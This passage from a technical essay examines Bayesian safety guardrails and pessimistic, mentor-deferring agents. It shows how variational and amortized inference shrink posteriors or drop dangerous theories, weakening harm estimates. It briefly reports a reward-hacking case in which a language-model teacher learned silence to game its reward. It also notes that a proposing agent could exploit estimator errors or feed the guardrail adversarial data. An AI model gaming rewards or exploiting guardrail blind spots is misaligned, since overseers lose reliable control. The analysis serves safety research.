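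Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any α above about 0.001. When all theories are equally likely, the set holds only about 1/α of them, so an α of 0.01 admits 100 of the 1,024 lists at the start, and the true one has a 90% chance of being left out. The inference in this experiment was exact, so the losses came from α alone. An approximation that discarded the same theories would leave the guardrail with the same estimates.

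### What stands between the theorem and a working guardrail

The first of several open problems that Bengio and colleagues list is overcaution. Some simple theories fit any amount of data but still predict harm from harmless actions, and nobody has shown how to limit how much they reduce an agent's usefulness.

Another difficulty is computing the posterior at all, which the researchers think amortized inference could do. The guardrail must also search for a cautious theory each time it evaluates an action. Because a full theory of the world may be too large to handle, the researchers suggest working with partial explanations, much as people tell themselves stories about what could go wrong. They also say that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

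The server example shows why. Leaving out a theory with a posterior probability of 0.001 changes the average risk by at most about 0.001, but it can change the worst case from 0.9 to 0.002. A system that draws theories at random from an exact posterior would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding that theory at least once. The worst-case guardrail tolerates a larger error in a theory's probability, but only if the system has found the theory.

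Approximation error is also on the list. The researchers ask how to correct conservatively for a learned estimator's dangerous mistakes, and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit them. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is hopeful because such estimators can converge to the true posterior as computing power grows, without needing unlimited data. If so, more computing power would make the guardrail safer. But this convergence holds only in the limit, and a guardrail in use has a finite computing budget and an error of unknown size. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by limited computing power.

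In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting existing language models into guardrails as a short-term measure. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that predict whether an agent's actions will lead to harm. It found that a model could have good overall accuracy and still miss many dangers, because most actions are harmless and easy to judge correctly.

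### Pessimistic agents that ask a mentor

A guardrail that can only block actions leaves an agent stuck when every option looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can hand such cases to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. Their design combines the caution of the worst-case guardrail with the deference of the off-switch game.

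The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability passes a chosen level, such as 95%. It then looks for the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward that mentor would expect in that world. If this exceeds the worst-case reward of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when each plan would earn nothing under at least one of the models the agent kept.

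Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause, on its own initiative, an event of a kind that has never happened before. The designers don't have to foresee the event or be able to describe it. For any such event, the agent also considers a twin of the true model, identical except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until then, both models predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If the twin is in the agent's set, the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent will either do something else or ask the mentor. The mentor could still cause the event, so the result protects people only from disasters that the mentor would avoid.

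This requires great pessimism. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − level) / (c × w), where w is the prior of the true model and c is the twin's prior as a fraction of w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a level of 99.99% limits the chance to 10%. A level of 99% gives a limit of 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never above 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while at the start can raise w considerably. However, the twin's posterior can never be more than c times the true model's, which here is about 1% at most. The agent's safety therefore depends on very improbable models, which an approximation can easily lose.

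In the server example, an agent using a 95% level would ignore the alarm theory even with an exact posterior, because the idle and backup theories already have a combined probability of 98%. At 99% it would include the alarm theory, unless its inference put that theory's probability below 1%, half the correct value. This way of choosing theories is therefore fragile, and in that respect it is closer to the averaging guardrail than to the worst-case one.

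A pessimistic agent can still be useful. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run it gets at least as much reward as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads always gives twice as much reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit, with no guarantee for any particular number of steps. The design also requires too much computation unless the class of models is very simple. The researchers expect better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning to help, but a heuristic that discards unlikely models would remove the protection.

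The same idea works for imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that pursues a reward but must stay statistically close to a model of human behavior. A Bayesian model of a person can't completely rule out actions the person would never take, and the agent can exploit those small probabilities to get more reward. In the paper's experiment, a language model played a teacher and was rewarded for positive replies from a simulated student. It learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and silence was scored as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward.

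Their remedy uses the same set of plausible theories as the worst-case guardrail, but gives each action the lowest probability it has under any theory in the set. Suppose that under one theory a person would answer a message with probability 0.7 and ignore it with probability 0.3, while under another these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest values are 0.2 for answering and 0.3 for ignoring. These add up to 0.5, so the agent asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.5. If the true theory is in the set, the agent is never more likely to imitate an action than the person is to take it, so it never imitates an action the person would never take.

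Cohen and colleagues could not test this remedy, because nobody knows how to approximate it with a reasonable amount of computation. They suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might be partial progress. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers every relevant peak of the posterior.

The essay *Safety cases for Pessimism* outlines a trainable version. An adversary learns a model of the world that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting the data almost as well as the best model. The agent then trains inside this model. Because the adversary searches for dangerous theories directly, the method doesn't depend on random draws from a posterior to find them, but it protects the agent only from the theories the adversary finds. To keep the agent from becoming too cautious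 to act, the essay suggests adding data about actions that turned out fine and being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying. The agent could then ignore far-fetched dangers unrelated to those questions.

An agent can also decide when to ask for help without a posterior. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that the Bayesian approach needs a prior containing the true model, or something close to it, and an environment simple enough for inference. Their agent instead assumes that an action a mentor took safely in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, the rate of asking and the extra risk compared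 with the mentor both go to zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this approach to environments that the agent's actions can change permanently. An underdispersed posterior can't undermine these guarantees, but they fail if two situations that look alike require different actions.

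## Variational inference: why it usually shrinks the posterior

Variational inference is one of the most popular ways to compute the approximate posteriors that deference and refusal depend on. It is known for making these posteriors too narrow, and it usually does, but the exceptions affect when a safety trigger fails.

### Inference as a search for the best fit

The method searches a family of simple distributions for the member q closest to the exact posterior p. As Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) explain in *Variational Inference*, the usual measure of closeness is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

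KL(q‖p) = average under q of ln(q/p)

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly, because it contains the unknown posterior. But the posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the evidence, and the evidence is the same for every q. Leaving it out gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = average under q of ln(prior × likelihood) − average under q of ln q

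ln(evidence) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖p)

The left side of the second equation is fixed, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. In the folder example, prior times likelihood was 0.18 for temporary files and 0.09 for records. Even odds on the two theories have an ELBO of −1.37, while certainty that the files are temporary has an ELBO of −1.71, so we can tell that even odds are the better approximation without calculating the evidence, 0.27.

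The forward KL divergence swaps the two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = average under p of ln(p/q)

The reverse KL weights each error by q, so a possibility to which q assigns zero probability adds nothing to the average. The forward KL weights errors by p, and becomes infinite if q assigns zero probability to anything that is possible under p. The forward KL is hard to use, even though it seems safer, because averaging under p requires the posterior that the method is supposed to find.

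The most common family, mean-field, treats the unknowns as independent. A standard algorithm adjusts the distribution of one unknown at a time until the ELBO stops rising. It can stop before reaching the highest possible ELBO. Blei and colleagues started it from ten random points on one set of images and reached a different ELBO each time. But it was orders of magnitude faster than a Markov chain Monte Carlo method at sorting images by color. They recommend variational inference for jobs like modeling a billion documents for a search engine, and Monte Carlo for small, expensive datasets where precision matters. A guardrail for a large AI system would need both scale and precision.

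### Correlated unknowns

Suppose an agent wants to run two programs on a server with 10 gigabytes of free memory. It expects each program to need 4 gigabytes, with a standard deviation of 1 gigabyte. Both programs read the same database, whose size the agent doesn't know, so if one needs more memory than expected, the other probably does too. The correlation between their memory needs is 0.9. The server crashes if the programs together need more than 10 gigabytes. If the posterior is Gaussian, the exact probability of a crash is 15%.

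The mean-field approximation gets both averages right but reports a variance of 0.19 for each program instead of 1. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) gives the general formula for Gaussian posteriors. The reported variance of each unknown is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. This is the variance that would remain if we knew the values of all the other unknowns. For two unknowns with variance 1 and correlation ρ, it equals 1 − ρ², which here is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The agent doesn't know what the other program needs, so this variance understates its uncertainty.

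The exact posterior is a long, narrow ridge along which both programs' needs rise together. A mean-field distribution q can't tilt to follow it. If q were as wide as the ridge is long, it would cover cases where one program needs far more than expected and the other far less. The exact posterior gives those cases almost no probability, and the reverse KL penalizes q heavily for including them, so the best q is small enough to fit within the ridge's narrow width.

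The variance of the total is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance, or 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8. The mean-field approximation has no covariance and gives a variance of only 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. This lowers the estimated risk of a crash to 0.06%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would let the programs run.

Suppose instead that the programs divide a fixed amount of work, so one needs less memory when the other needs more. With a correlation of −0.9, the exact variance of the total is 0.2, and the mean-field figure of 0.38 is too large.

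| Correlation | Variance of the total: exact | Mean-field, reverse KL | Mean-field, forward KL | Crash risk: exact | Mean-field, reverse KL | Mean-field, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 | 15% | 0.06% | 8% |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.0004% | 0.06% | 8% |

Each mean-field method gives the same answer in both rows because it discards the correlation. Whether that is dangerous depends on which combination of unknowns decides the safety question. *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023) measures the worst case as the smallest ratio of reported to exact variance over all weighted sums of the unknowns. In this example, that ratio is 0.1 whether the correlation is positive or negative.

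Switching to the forward KL helps with the first row but still gives only half the true risk, and in the second row it would make the guardrail block a safe action. No other measure of closeness would fix everything either. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that if the exact posterior has correlations, an approximation without them can match at most one of three things: the variance of each unknown, the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. For Gaussians, the forward KL matches the variances and the reverse KL matches the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix.

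The error can grow with the number of unknowns. With 100 unknowns of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, Margossian and Saul's formula gives each a variance of about 0.5. The variance of their total is then 50.5 instead of 5,050. Yet the reverse KL divergence, which the method minimizes, is only about 1.8 nats, or 0.018 per unknown. Margossian and Saul prove that in this kind of problem the divergence per unknown shrinks to zero as unknowns are added, while each variance stays too small by a constant factor. A low divergence per unknown is therefore no evidence that the variances are right.

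Much weaker correlations can stop an AI from deferring. In the Gaussian off-switch example with a fallible human, the AI stopped deferring when the reported standard deviation was below about 58% of the exact one. If the plan's value is the sum of two equally uncertain parts, a correlation of about two thirds between them shrinks the reported standard deviation that far.

### Theories that disappear

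Variational inference can also leave out an entire theory. Suppose q omits a theory with a posterior probability of 0.02, like the alarm theory in the hospital server example, and scales up the others so they sum to 1. Each remaining probability is then too large by a factor of 1/0.98, so the reverse KL is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats. The forward KL is infinite. Treating the two programs' memory needs as independent gives a reverse KL of 0.83 nats, about forty times as much as omitting the alarm theory.

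A small penalty for leaving out a theory isn't enough to make the approximation q drop it. If q can assign any probability to each theory, the best q is the exact posterior. But q can drop a theory when the approximating family can't represent it together with the others. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that this happens to mean-field approximations when the posterior consists of well-separated clusters.

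Suppose the alarm theory claims that the server is connected to patients' monitors and that it sends alarms to nurses. Usually both claims are true or neither is. An approximation that treats them as independent can't give weight to "both" and "neither" without also giving weight to "only one". If "only one" were impossible, giving it any weight would make the reverse KL infinite, so the best approximation would put all its weight on either "both" or "neither". The table shows what happens when each of the two ways for only one claim to be true has a probability of 0.5%.

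| | Exact posterior | Mean-field, reverse KL | Mean-field, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to monitors | 2.5% | 0.53% | 2.5% |
| Sends alarms | 2.5% | 0.53% | 2.5% |
| Both | 2% | 0.003% | 0.06% |

Minimizing the reverse KL gives the dangerous combination a probability about 700 times too low. The forward KL gives each fact the right probability but treats the facts as independent. In both cases, a worst-case guardrail with an α of 0.001 would no longer include the combination.

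Variational inference can discard the likelier of two theories. If the theories form separate clusters in the posterior and the approximation keeps only one, its divergence from the exact posterior is −ln of that cluster's probability, plus the error from simplifying the cluster. If the likelier theory contains two pairs of unknowns with correlations of 0.9, ignoring those correlations adds 1.66 nats. Sheng and colleagues' formula then implies that the method drops this theory in favor of an uncorrelated rival unless the likelier theory's posterior probability is above 84%. At 83%, the approximation would contain only the rival, so an AI could become certain of a theory with a 17% probability under the exact posterior, just because that theory is easier to approximate.

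In Sheng and colleagues' experiment with two equally probable bell-shaped clusters, the approximation covered only one once they were far enough apart, and the search's starting point determined which. Rotating the axes can help with two clusters, but Sheng and colleagues leave a general remedy for more clusters to future work. According to *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024), the search can also lose a cluster when the family of approximations is flexible enough to contain the exact posterior. The approximation's clusters may line up with each other as the search goes on, or the weight of one may shrink to nothing.

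Losing some of the posterior's clusters can be harmless. A model that sorts images into groups fits equally well if groups 1 and 2 swap names, so its posterior has many clusters that describe the same grouping. Blei and colleagues note that one of them is enough for finding the groups or predicting new data. The loss is a concern for a guardrail when the clusters imply the same predictions on past data but different predictions about harm.

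### Neural networks and the gaps between data

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. It should be unsure about inputs unlike those it trained on, because many settings of the weights fit the training data but give different predictions elsewhere. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) asked whether two popular approximations preserve this uncertainty. One is mean-field inference with Gaussian weights. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each prediction and uses the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty.

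"On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks" proves that, in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the mean-field variance often can't rise much between two inputs. Take two inputs on a line through the origin, one on each side of it. At any point on this line that is closer to the origin than both inputs, the mean-field variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each input, it can't exceed about 0.14 at such a point, however little training data lies nearby. With dropout, as long as it isn't applied to the inputs, the variance in between can't exceed the larger of the two variances.

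These limits come from treating the weights as independent. The variance that the output weights add to a prediction is then a sum of squared unit activations, each multiplied by a positive number. This sum curves upward like a bowl, so it can't form a hump between two low points. Correlated weights would add negative terms, which could create one. Since the limits apply to every distribution in the family, a better optimizer or a different prior would not remove them.

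The exact posterior can be more uncertain between clusters of data than at them. On a small dataset with two clusters of inputs, an accurate but slow Monte Carlo method and exact inference in an infinitely wide network both gave clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters, while mean-field inference and dropout were as confident there as at the data.

Deeper networks are less limited in theory. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers and enough units, both approximations can come arbitrarily close to any continuous pattern of averages and variances. But in their experiments, standard deviations between the clusters were still often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. When they started training from a solution with the right uncertainty between the clusters, raising the ELBO removed that uncertainty, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

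They also tested how this affects a system that asks when it is unsure. In active learning, a model repeatedly requests the correct answer for the case it is most uncertain about. The data came from ship propulsion systems. Each model started with 5 labeled cases and requested 50 more. The table gives the resulting errors on a scale where always predicting zero scores about 1.

| Method | Hidden layers | Error, cases chosen by uncertainty | Error, cases chosen at random |
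|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, querying the most uncertain cases worked much worse than querying cases at random. The mean-field model never selected cases from the clusters nearest the center of the data, and selected too many from those at the edges. With four layers, its choices were about as useful as random ones. Exact inference cut the error by two thirds, so the model itself was suitable for the task.

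*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) is more optimistic about depth and argues that independent weights in several layers can act like correlated weights in one. Suppose one path through a network multiplies an input by a × b and another by a × c, where a, b and c are independent weights. Both products contain a, so they tend to be large together. If all three weights have a mean of 1, a has a variance of 1, and b and c have variances of 0.05, the correlation between the products is 0.91. The paper proves that three layers of weights are enough to make any pair of entries in the combined matrix correlated, at least in networks without nonlinear units. It also proves that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match essentially any continuous distribution over predictions if it is wide enough.

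They point out that this doesn't show that training will find such a distribution. They also sampled actual posteriors for networks with about 1,000 weights, and found that ignoring correlations between weights did a lot of damage in shallow networks but very little in deeper ones. But the test deliberately examined one peak at a time, so it didn't measure the loss of theories from other peaks.

For larger networks, Farquhar and colleagues compared published results on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. With one method, SWAG, versions with and without correlations had similar accuracy. The version without correlations had about twice the expected calibration error (0.046 against 0.020 in one network and 0.057 against 0.028 in another), though they describe its calibration as only marginally worse. In another comparison, the mean-field method was better calibrated, with an error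 of 0.029 against 0.080, but the two methods differed in more than how they treated correlations.

The theorems in the two papers are compatible. Foong and colleagues compare predictions with those of the exact posterior, including in regions without data, while Farquhar and colleagues look mainly at the weights and at benchmark scores. The comparison by Foong and colleagues is more relevant to a safety trigger, because a benchmark average is a poor guide to how a model handles rare, unfamiliar inputs. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if they are wrong, people who rely on these uncertainty estimates could cause accidents.

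### Too wide near the data, too narrow elsewhere

Mean-field inference can overstate the variance of predictions. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, studied linear regression, where they could compute the exact posterior. They proved that, if the prior treats all directions alike, the average mean-field variance of predictions on the training inputs is never below the exact average and is usually above it. For test inputs equally likely to point in any direction, the average is too low, as people expected.

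Mean-field variational inference treats a model's weights as independent, so it can understate uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a model predicts an outcome from two inputs that were always equal in training. The data determine the sum of the two weights well but don't constrain their difference, so the weights are negatively correlated in the posterior. Say each weight has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9. For inputs that are both 1, like the equal inputs in training, the prediction depends on the sum of the weights. Its exact variance is 0.2, and its mean-field variance is 0.38. For inputs of 1 and −1, which are unlike anything in training, the prediction depends on the difference. Its exact variance is 3.8, but its mean-field variance is still 0.38.

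A safety trigger based on these variances would make a system defer too often on familiar cases and too rarely on unfamiliar ones. Tests on cases like the training data would make the trigger look too cautious, and someone might then raise its threshold.

Odgers and colleagues found that the two errors balance, in that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance averages 1 over the main axes of the exact posterior. In this example the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1. In high dimensions, the excess can be much larger. Suppose all the training inputs lie along a single diagonal direction, and the data have reduced the variance in that direction from 1 to 0.01. With two weights, the mean-field variance is about 0.02 in every direction, which is twice the exact value along the data and a fiftieth of the exact value at right angles to the data. With 1,024 weights, it is about 0.91 in every direction. That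 is close to the exact value at right angles to the data but about 90 times too large along the data, where the approximation shows almost none of the reduction in variance.

On several real regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues rescaled the mean-field variance to make its predictions match the exact ones as closely as possible. The best scaling factor was below 1 for training data and similar test data. For unfamiliar test data it was always higher, and often above 1. They suggest that the factors below 1 may partly explain why artificially narrowed, or "cold", posteriors often predict better. The evidence from neural networks is still thin. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on a simple curve, and the one with 512 units per layer was much less certain near the data than the one with 16. Foong and colleagues had also found mean-field networks somewhat too uncertain at the data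 clusters, but far too confident between them.

The total variance of a prediction can also look right while its epistemic part, which a trigger relies on, is too small. A Gaussian process is a model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors* (Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner, 2020) found that fitting one by variational inference tends to attribute most of the variance to noise that is the same for every input. The training objective measures how well the model fits the data using the noise alone, and includes uncertainty about the function only as a penalty. The model's total variance may be about right on average, but it hardly increases for unfamiliar inputs.

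### When variational inference is overconfident

The common belief that variational inference understates uncertainty is most reliable for the variance of a single unknown. Margossian and Saul proved that, for a Gaussian posterior with correlations, mean-field inference with the reverse KL never overstates the variance of any one unknown and understates at least one. They also tested six non-Gaussian posteriors. The approximation overstated some individual variances, but on average it understated them in all six cases.

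If the exact variance is 1 but the approximation gives 0.19, a nominal 95% interval based on the approximation would contain the truth only about 61% of the time, assuming the model is right and there are plenty of data. *Bend to Mend* (Liu and Li, 2025) confirms that intervals from variational inference tend to contain the truth too rarely, and proposes a correction.

Variational inference can understate or overstate the uncertainty of predictions and other combinations of unknowns. Mean-field inference with the reverse KL is likely to understate the risk if several uncertain quantities could all turn out badly for the same reason, as with the two programs that read one database. It is likely to overstate the uncertainty of quantities that the data already determine precisely. If the exact posterior has no correlations and the search succeeds, the mean-field approximation loses no accuracy.

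The variances also depend on which divergence is minimized. Margossian and colleagues ranked several divergences by the variances they produce when an uncorrelated Gaussian approximates a correlated one. The reverse KL always gives smaller variances than the forward KL, and Rényi divergences fall in between. Divergences that compare the slopes of the two log-densities are more extreme and can shrink a variance to zero or make it infinite, depending on which distribution they average over.

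## Amortized inference: networks trained to produce posteriors

A guardrail's posterior has to be updated whenever new evidence arrives, and ordinary variational inference would start a new search for an approximation each time. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance, by training one network that can handle each new case almost immediately. *Proof Flow* (2024), a study of language models that write formal proofs, describes this as using more computing power in training so that every later question needs less.

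Engineers can train such a network on simulated cases with known answers, or on scores that measure how well each theory fits the evidence. Networks trained on simulations often report posteriors that are too narrow, especially when there are few simulations. Networks trained on scores can miss some theories entirely.

### Learning from simulated cases

Many scientific models exist only as simulators, which are programs that take parameters, such as an infection rate, and produce data, such as a map of who is ill. Bayes' rule requires the probability of a particular map given those parameters, and this may be infeasible to calculate even when the program is easy to run.

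Neural posterior estimation avoids the Bayes' rule calculation. The researcher draws parameters θ from the prior, runs the simulator to get data x, and repeats this many times. A network then learns to output a distribution q(θ | x) that gives high probability to the parameters that produced each dataset. Its loss for each pair is −ln q(θ | x). In the folder example, about 900 of 1,000 simulated folders would hold temporary files and 100 would hold records. About 180 of the folders with temporary files and 90 of those with records would show a recent edit. Folders with records make up 90 of the 270 edited folders, so the network's loss is lowest when it gives records a probability of 1/3 for an edited folder, which is the exact posterior.

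Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier instead. Half of the pairs in its training set are genuine, and in the other half the parameters and the data come from different simulations. If d is the probability the ideal classifier gives to a pair being genuine, then

d / (1 − d) = P(x | θ) / P(x)

and multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. For the records theory and an edited folder, the ratio is 0.9/0.27, or about 3.3, which corresponds to a d of 0.77. Multiplying the ratio by the prior of 0.1 gives 1/3 again.

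### Why the posteriors should be wide but often aren't

The loss in neural posterior estimation, averaged over all the pairs of parameters θ and data x that the simulator could produce, equals the average forward KL divergence plus a constant. The forward KL requires draws from the exact posterior, and simulation supplies them because each θ is a draw from the posterior for the x it produced. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works only if the training data come from the assumed model.

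The forward KL penalizes omissions heavily. If a theory has a posterior probability of 2%, the loss in the cases where it is true is 3.9 under the exact posterior, but 9.2 for a network that gives it a probability of 0.01%. A network that can't represent the exact posterior should therefore tend to cover too much rather than too little.

This argument assumes unlimited simulations. In a finite training set with continuous data, no two datasets are the same, so the network is trained on only one value of θ for each x. It could minimize the training loss by memorizing that value and reporting no uncertainty. To learn the right posterior width, it has to generalize from simulations with similar data.

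Suppose the exact posterior is a bell curve that barely changes among similar datasets, and the network in effect fits a bell curve to the nearest few simulations. The best-fitting curve is too narrow on average, and its center is slightly off. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 82% of the time with five simulations nearby, 89% with ten, and 94% with a hundred. The network is overconfident even though it has minimized the right loss on the data it has. A classifier can overfit in a similar way. If it assigns probabilities too close to 0 or 1 when judging which pairs are genuine, its ratios become too extreme and the posterior too narrow.

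A network that can represent only a limited range of posteriors can be overconfident even with unlimited simulations. Suppose the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1 for half of all datasets and 3 for the other half, but the network can output only one width. The forward KL is lowest at a standard deviation of about 2.2. Nominal 95% intervals then contain the truth almost always when the exact standard deviation is 1 but only 86% of the time when it is 3, for an expected coverage of 93%. The network is overconfident only on the datasets where a system most needs to defer, and the average largely hides this.

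### Seven methods put to the test

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured the expected coverage of seven methods. Two of them, neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation, were amortized. The other five start over for each dataset. The simplest of these kept the parameters whose simulated data most resembled the real data, and another refined such a selection in rounds. The remaining three alternated between training a network and running new simulations at parameter values where the current posterior was high.

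The seven benchmarks ranged from an artificial problem to real scientific ones, such as inferring the masses of two colliding black holes from gravitational waves. None required inferring more than three parameters. The methods learned from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For the amortized methods, the researchers trained five networks for each number of simulations and checked coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. For the non-amortized methods, they repeated the whole inference on 300 datasets, except on benchmarks where this took too much computation.

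Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations and in the methods that start afresh, which are meant to save simulations. Running many simulations did not guarantee good coverage. Hermans and colleagues suggest that the methods that work in rounds may reinforce their own mistakes. Once a method wrongly gives a region a low probability, it runs fewer simulations there and so produces less of the evidence that could correct it. The methods that only compare simulated data with real data were also sometimes overconfident, because accepting rough matches can move the posterior as well as widen it.

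Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a single network did on average. The variance of such an ensemble is the average variance of its members plus the variance of their centers. If each member's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5 and their centers also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is 0.71. On one benchmark, larger ensembles had higher coverage. But ensembles could still be overconfident, and training each member on a different random resample of the simulations did not always help. Hermans and colleagues suspect that each member then had too little distinct data.

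An ensemble could keep a worst-case guardrail working, but not an averaging one. In the hospital server example, suppose four of five networks give the alarm theory no probability and the fifth gives it the exact 2%, so the average is 0.4%. A worst-case guardrail with an α of 0.001 would still include the theory and block the restart. An averaging guardrail would estimate the risk at about 0.5% and allow the restart.

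The amortized methods tended to be more conservative than the others, and they were much easier to test. Evaluating one on the benchmarks that all the methods could handle took about 200 days of processor time, compared with about 2,800 for a method that starts afresh for each dataset. Testing an amortized method also checks the network that people will use. The other methods need a new posterior for each dataset, so testing them checks only the procedure. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend amortized methods where reliability matters.

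### Later results, and very few simulations

Delaunoy's thesis updates this advice. Some newer methods that work in rounds train a network that is valid across a region around the observed data, so researchers can test its coverage there. The concern is now with models that sample from a posterior without providing its density, such as diffusion-style models and generative adversarial networks, because computing expected coverage requires the density. Many applied papers now report coverage, and researchers have developed "balanced" estimators, which add a training penalty that tends to widen the posterior.

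Delaunoy also studied inference with very few simulations, where ordinary neural posterior estimation could exclude most of the relevant parameter values. A single network's posterior captures uncertainty about the parameters but not about the network's weights. Delaunoy replaced the single network with a Bayesian neural network whose prior over weights makes its output start close to the simulator's prior. With about ten simulations, this network's coverage was adequate or only slightly too low. However, it might need up to a few orders of magnitude more simulations to match the accuracy of ordinary methods.

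A cosmology test had 1,800 simulated universes available for training and 200 for testing. A single network could be overconfident when trained on few of them, while the Bayesian network was conservative. Delaunoy had to weaken the prior to get useful predictions. The Bayesian network's weights came from mean-field variational inference, which Foong and colleagues had found far too confident between clusters of data. A well-chosen prior apparently offset much of that overconfidence here, but no theorem guarantees that it will elsewhere.

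### Data unlike the simulations

All these coverage tests use data from the simulator. If the simulator is wrong, real data may look like nothing in the training set, and Delaunoy warns that the network may then perform poorly. This error adds to the usual effects of misspecification. Suppose θ has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and x is θ plus noise with standard deviation 1. Almost every simulated x lies between −4 and 4. If a faulty sensor reports an x of 10, Bayes' rule gives a posterior centered on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is wrong because the model doesn't include faulty sensors. A network could be wrong in any direction and by any amount, because training didn't constrain its output at 10.

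Delaunoy cites experiments by Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke in which small, deliberately chosen changes to the data drastically changed the network's posterior, and describes such attacks as the worst case of misspecification. They are a particular concern for guardrails, because the agent proposing the actions may be able to influence the data the guardrail receives.

Minimizing the reverse KL instead of the forward KL can reduce the mismatch. The reverse KL requires only the prior and the likelihood for a given dataset, so the network can train on real data. Forward-KL training also needs the true parameters, which are known only for simulated data. In one of Mittal and colleagues' tests, the assumed model was a neural network, but the data came from a different kind of random curve. When both estimators were trained on simulations from the wrong model, the prediction error was 8.6 with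 the forward KL and 0.12 with the reverse KL. Training the reverse-KL estimator on data from the random curves reduced its error to 0.055. These figures measure only predictive accuracy, and a posterior can predict well even if it is too narrow.

In another test by Mittal and colleagues, the task was to find the centers of two clusters of points. Because the cluster labels are interchangeable, the posterior has at least two peaks. The table compares two amortized estimators of the same design with the prior. The last column gives the squared distance from Markov chain Monte Carlo samples.

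| Source of the estimate | Prediction error | Distance from the reference posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| Reverse KL | 0.47 | 3.00 |
| Prior | 5.00 | 4.01 |

The reverse-KL estimator predicted better but was much further from the posterior, because it covered only one labeling of the clusters. That does no harm here, but anyone choosing between the estimators by prediction error would pick the one that drops peaks of the posterior, even in problems where a dropped peak represents a different theory about harm.

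### GFlowNets: drawing theories in proportion to their scores

In many problems, a theory's score (its prior times its likelihood) is easy to compute even though the evidence is not. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) learn to sample theories with probabilities proportional to their scores. They are one candidate for doing the inference in the Scientist AI proposal.

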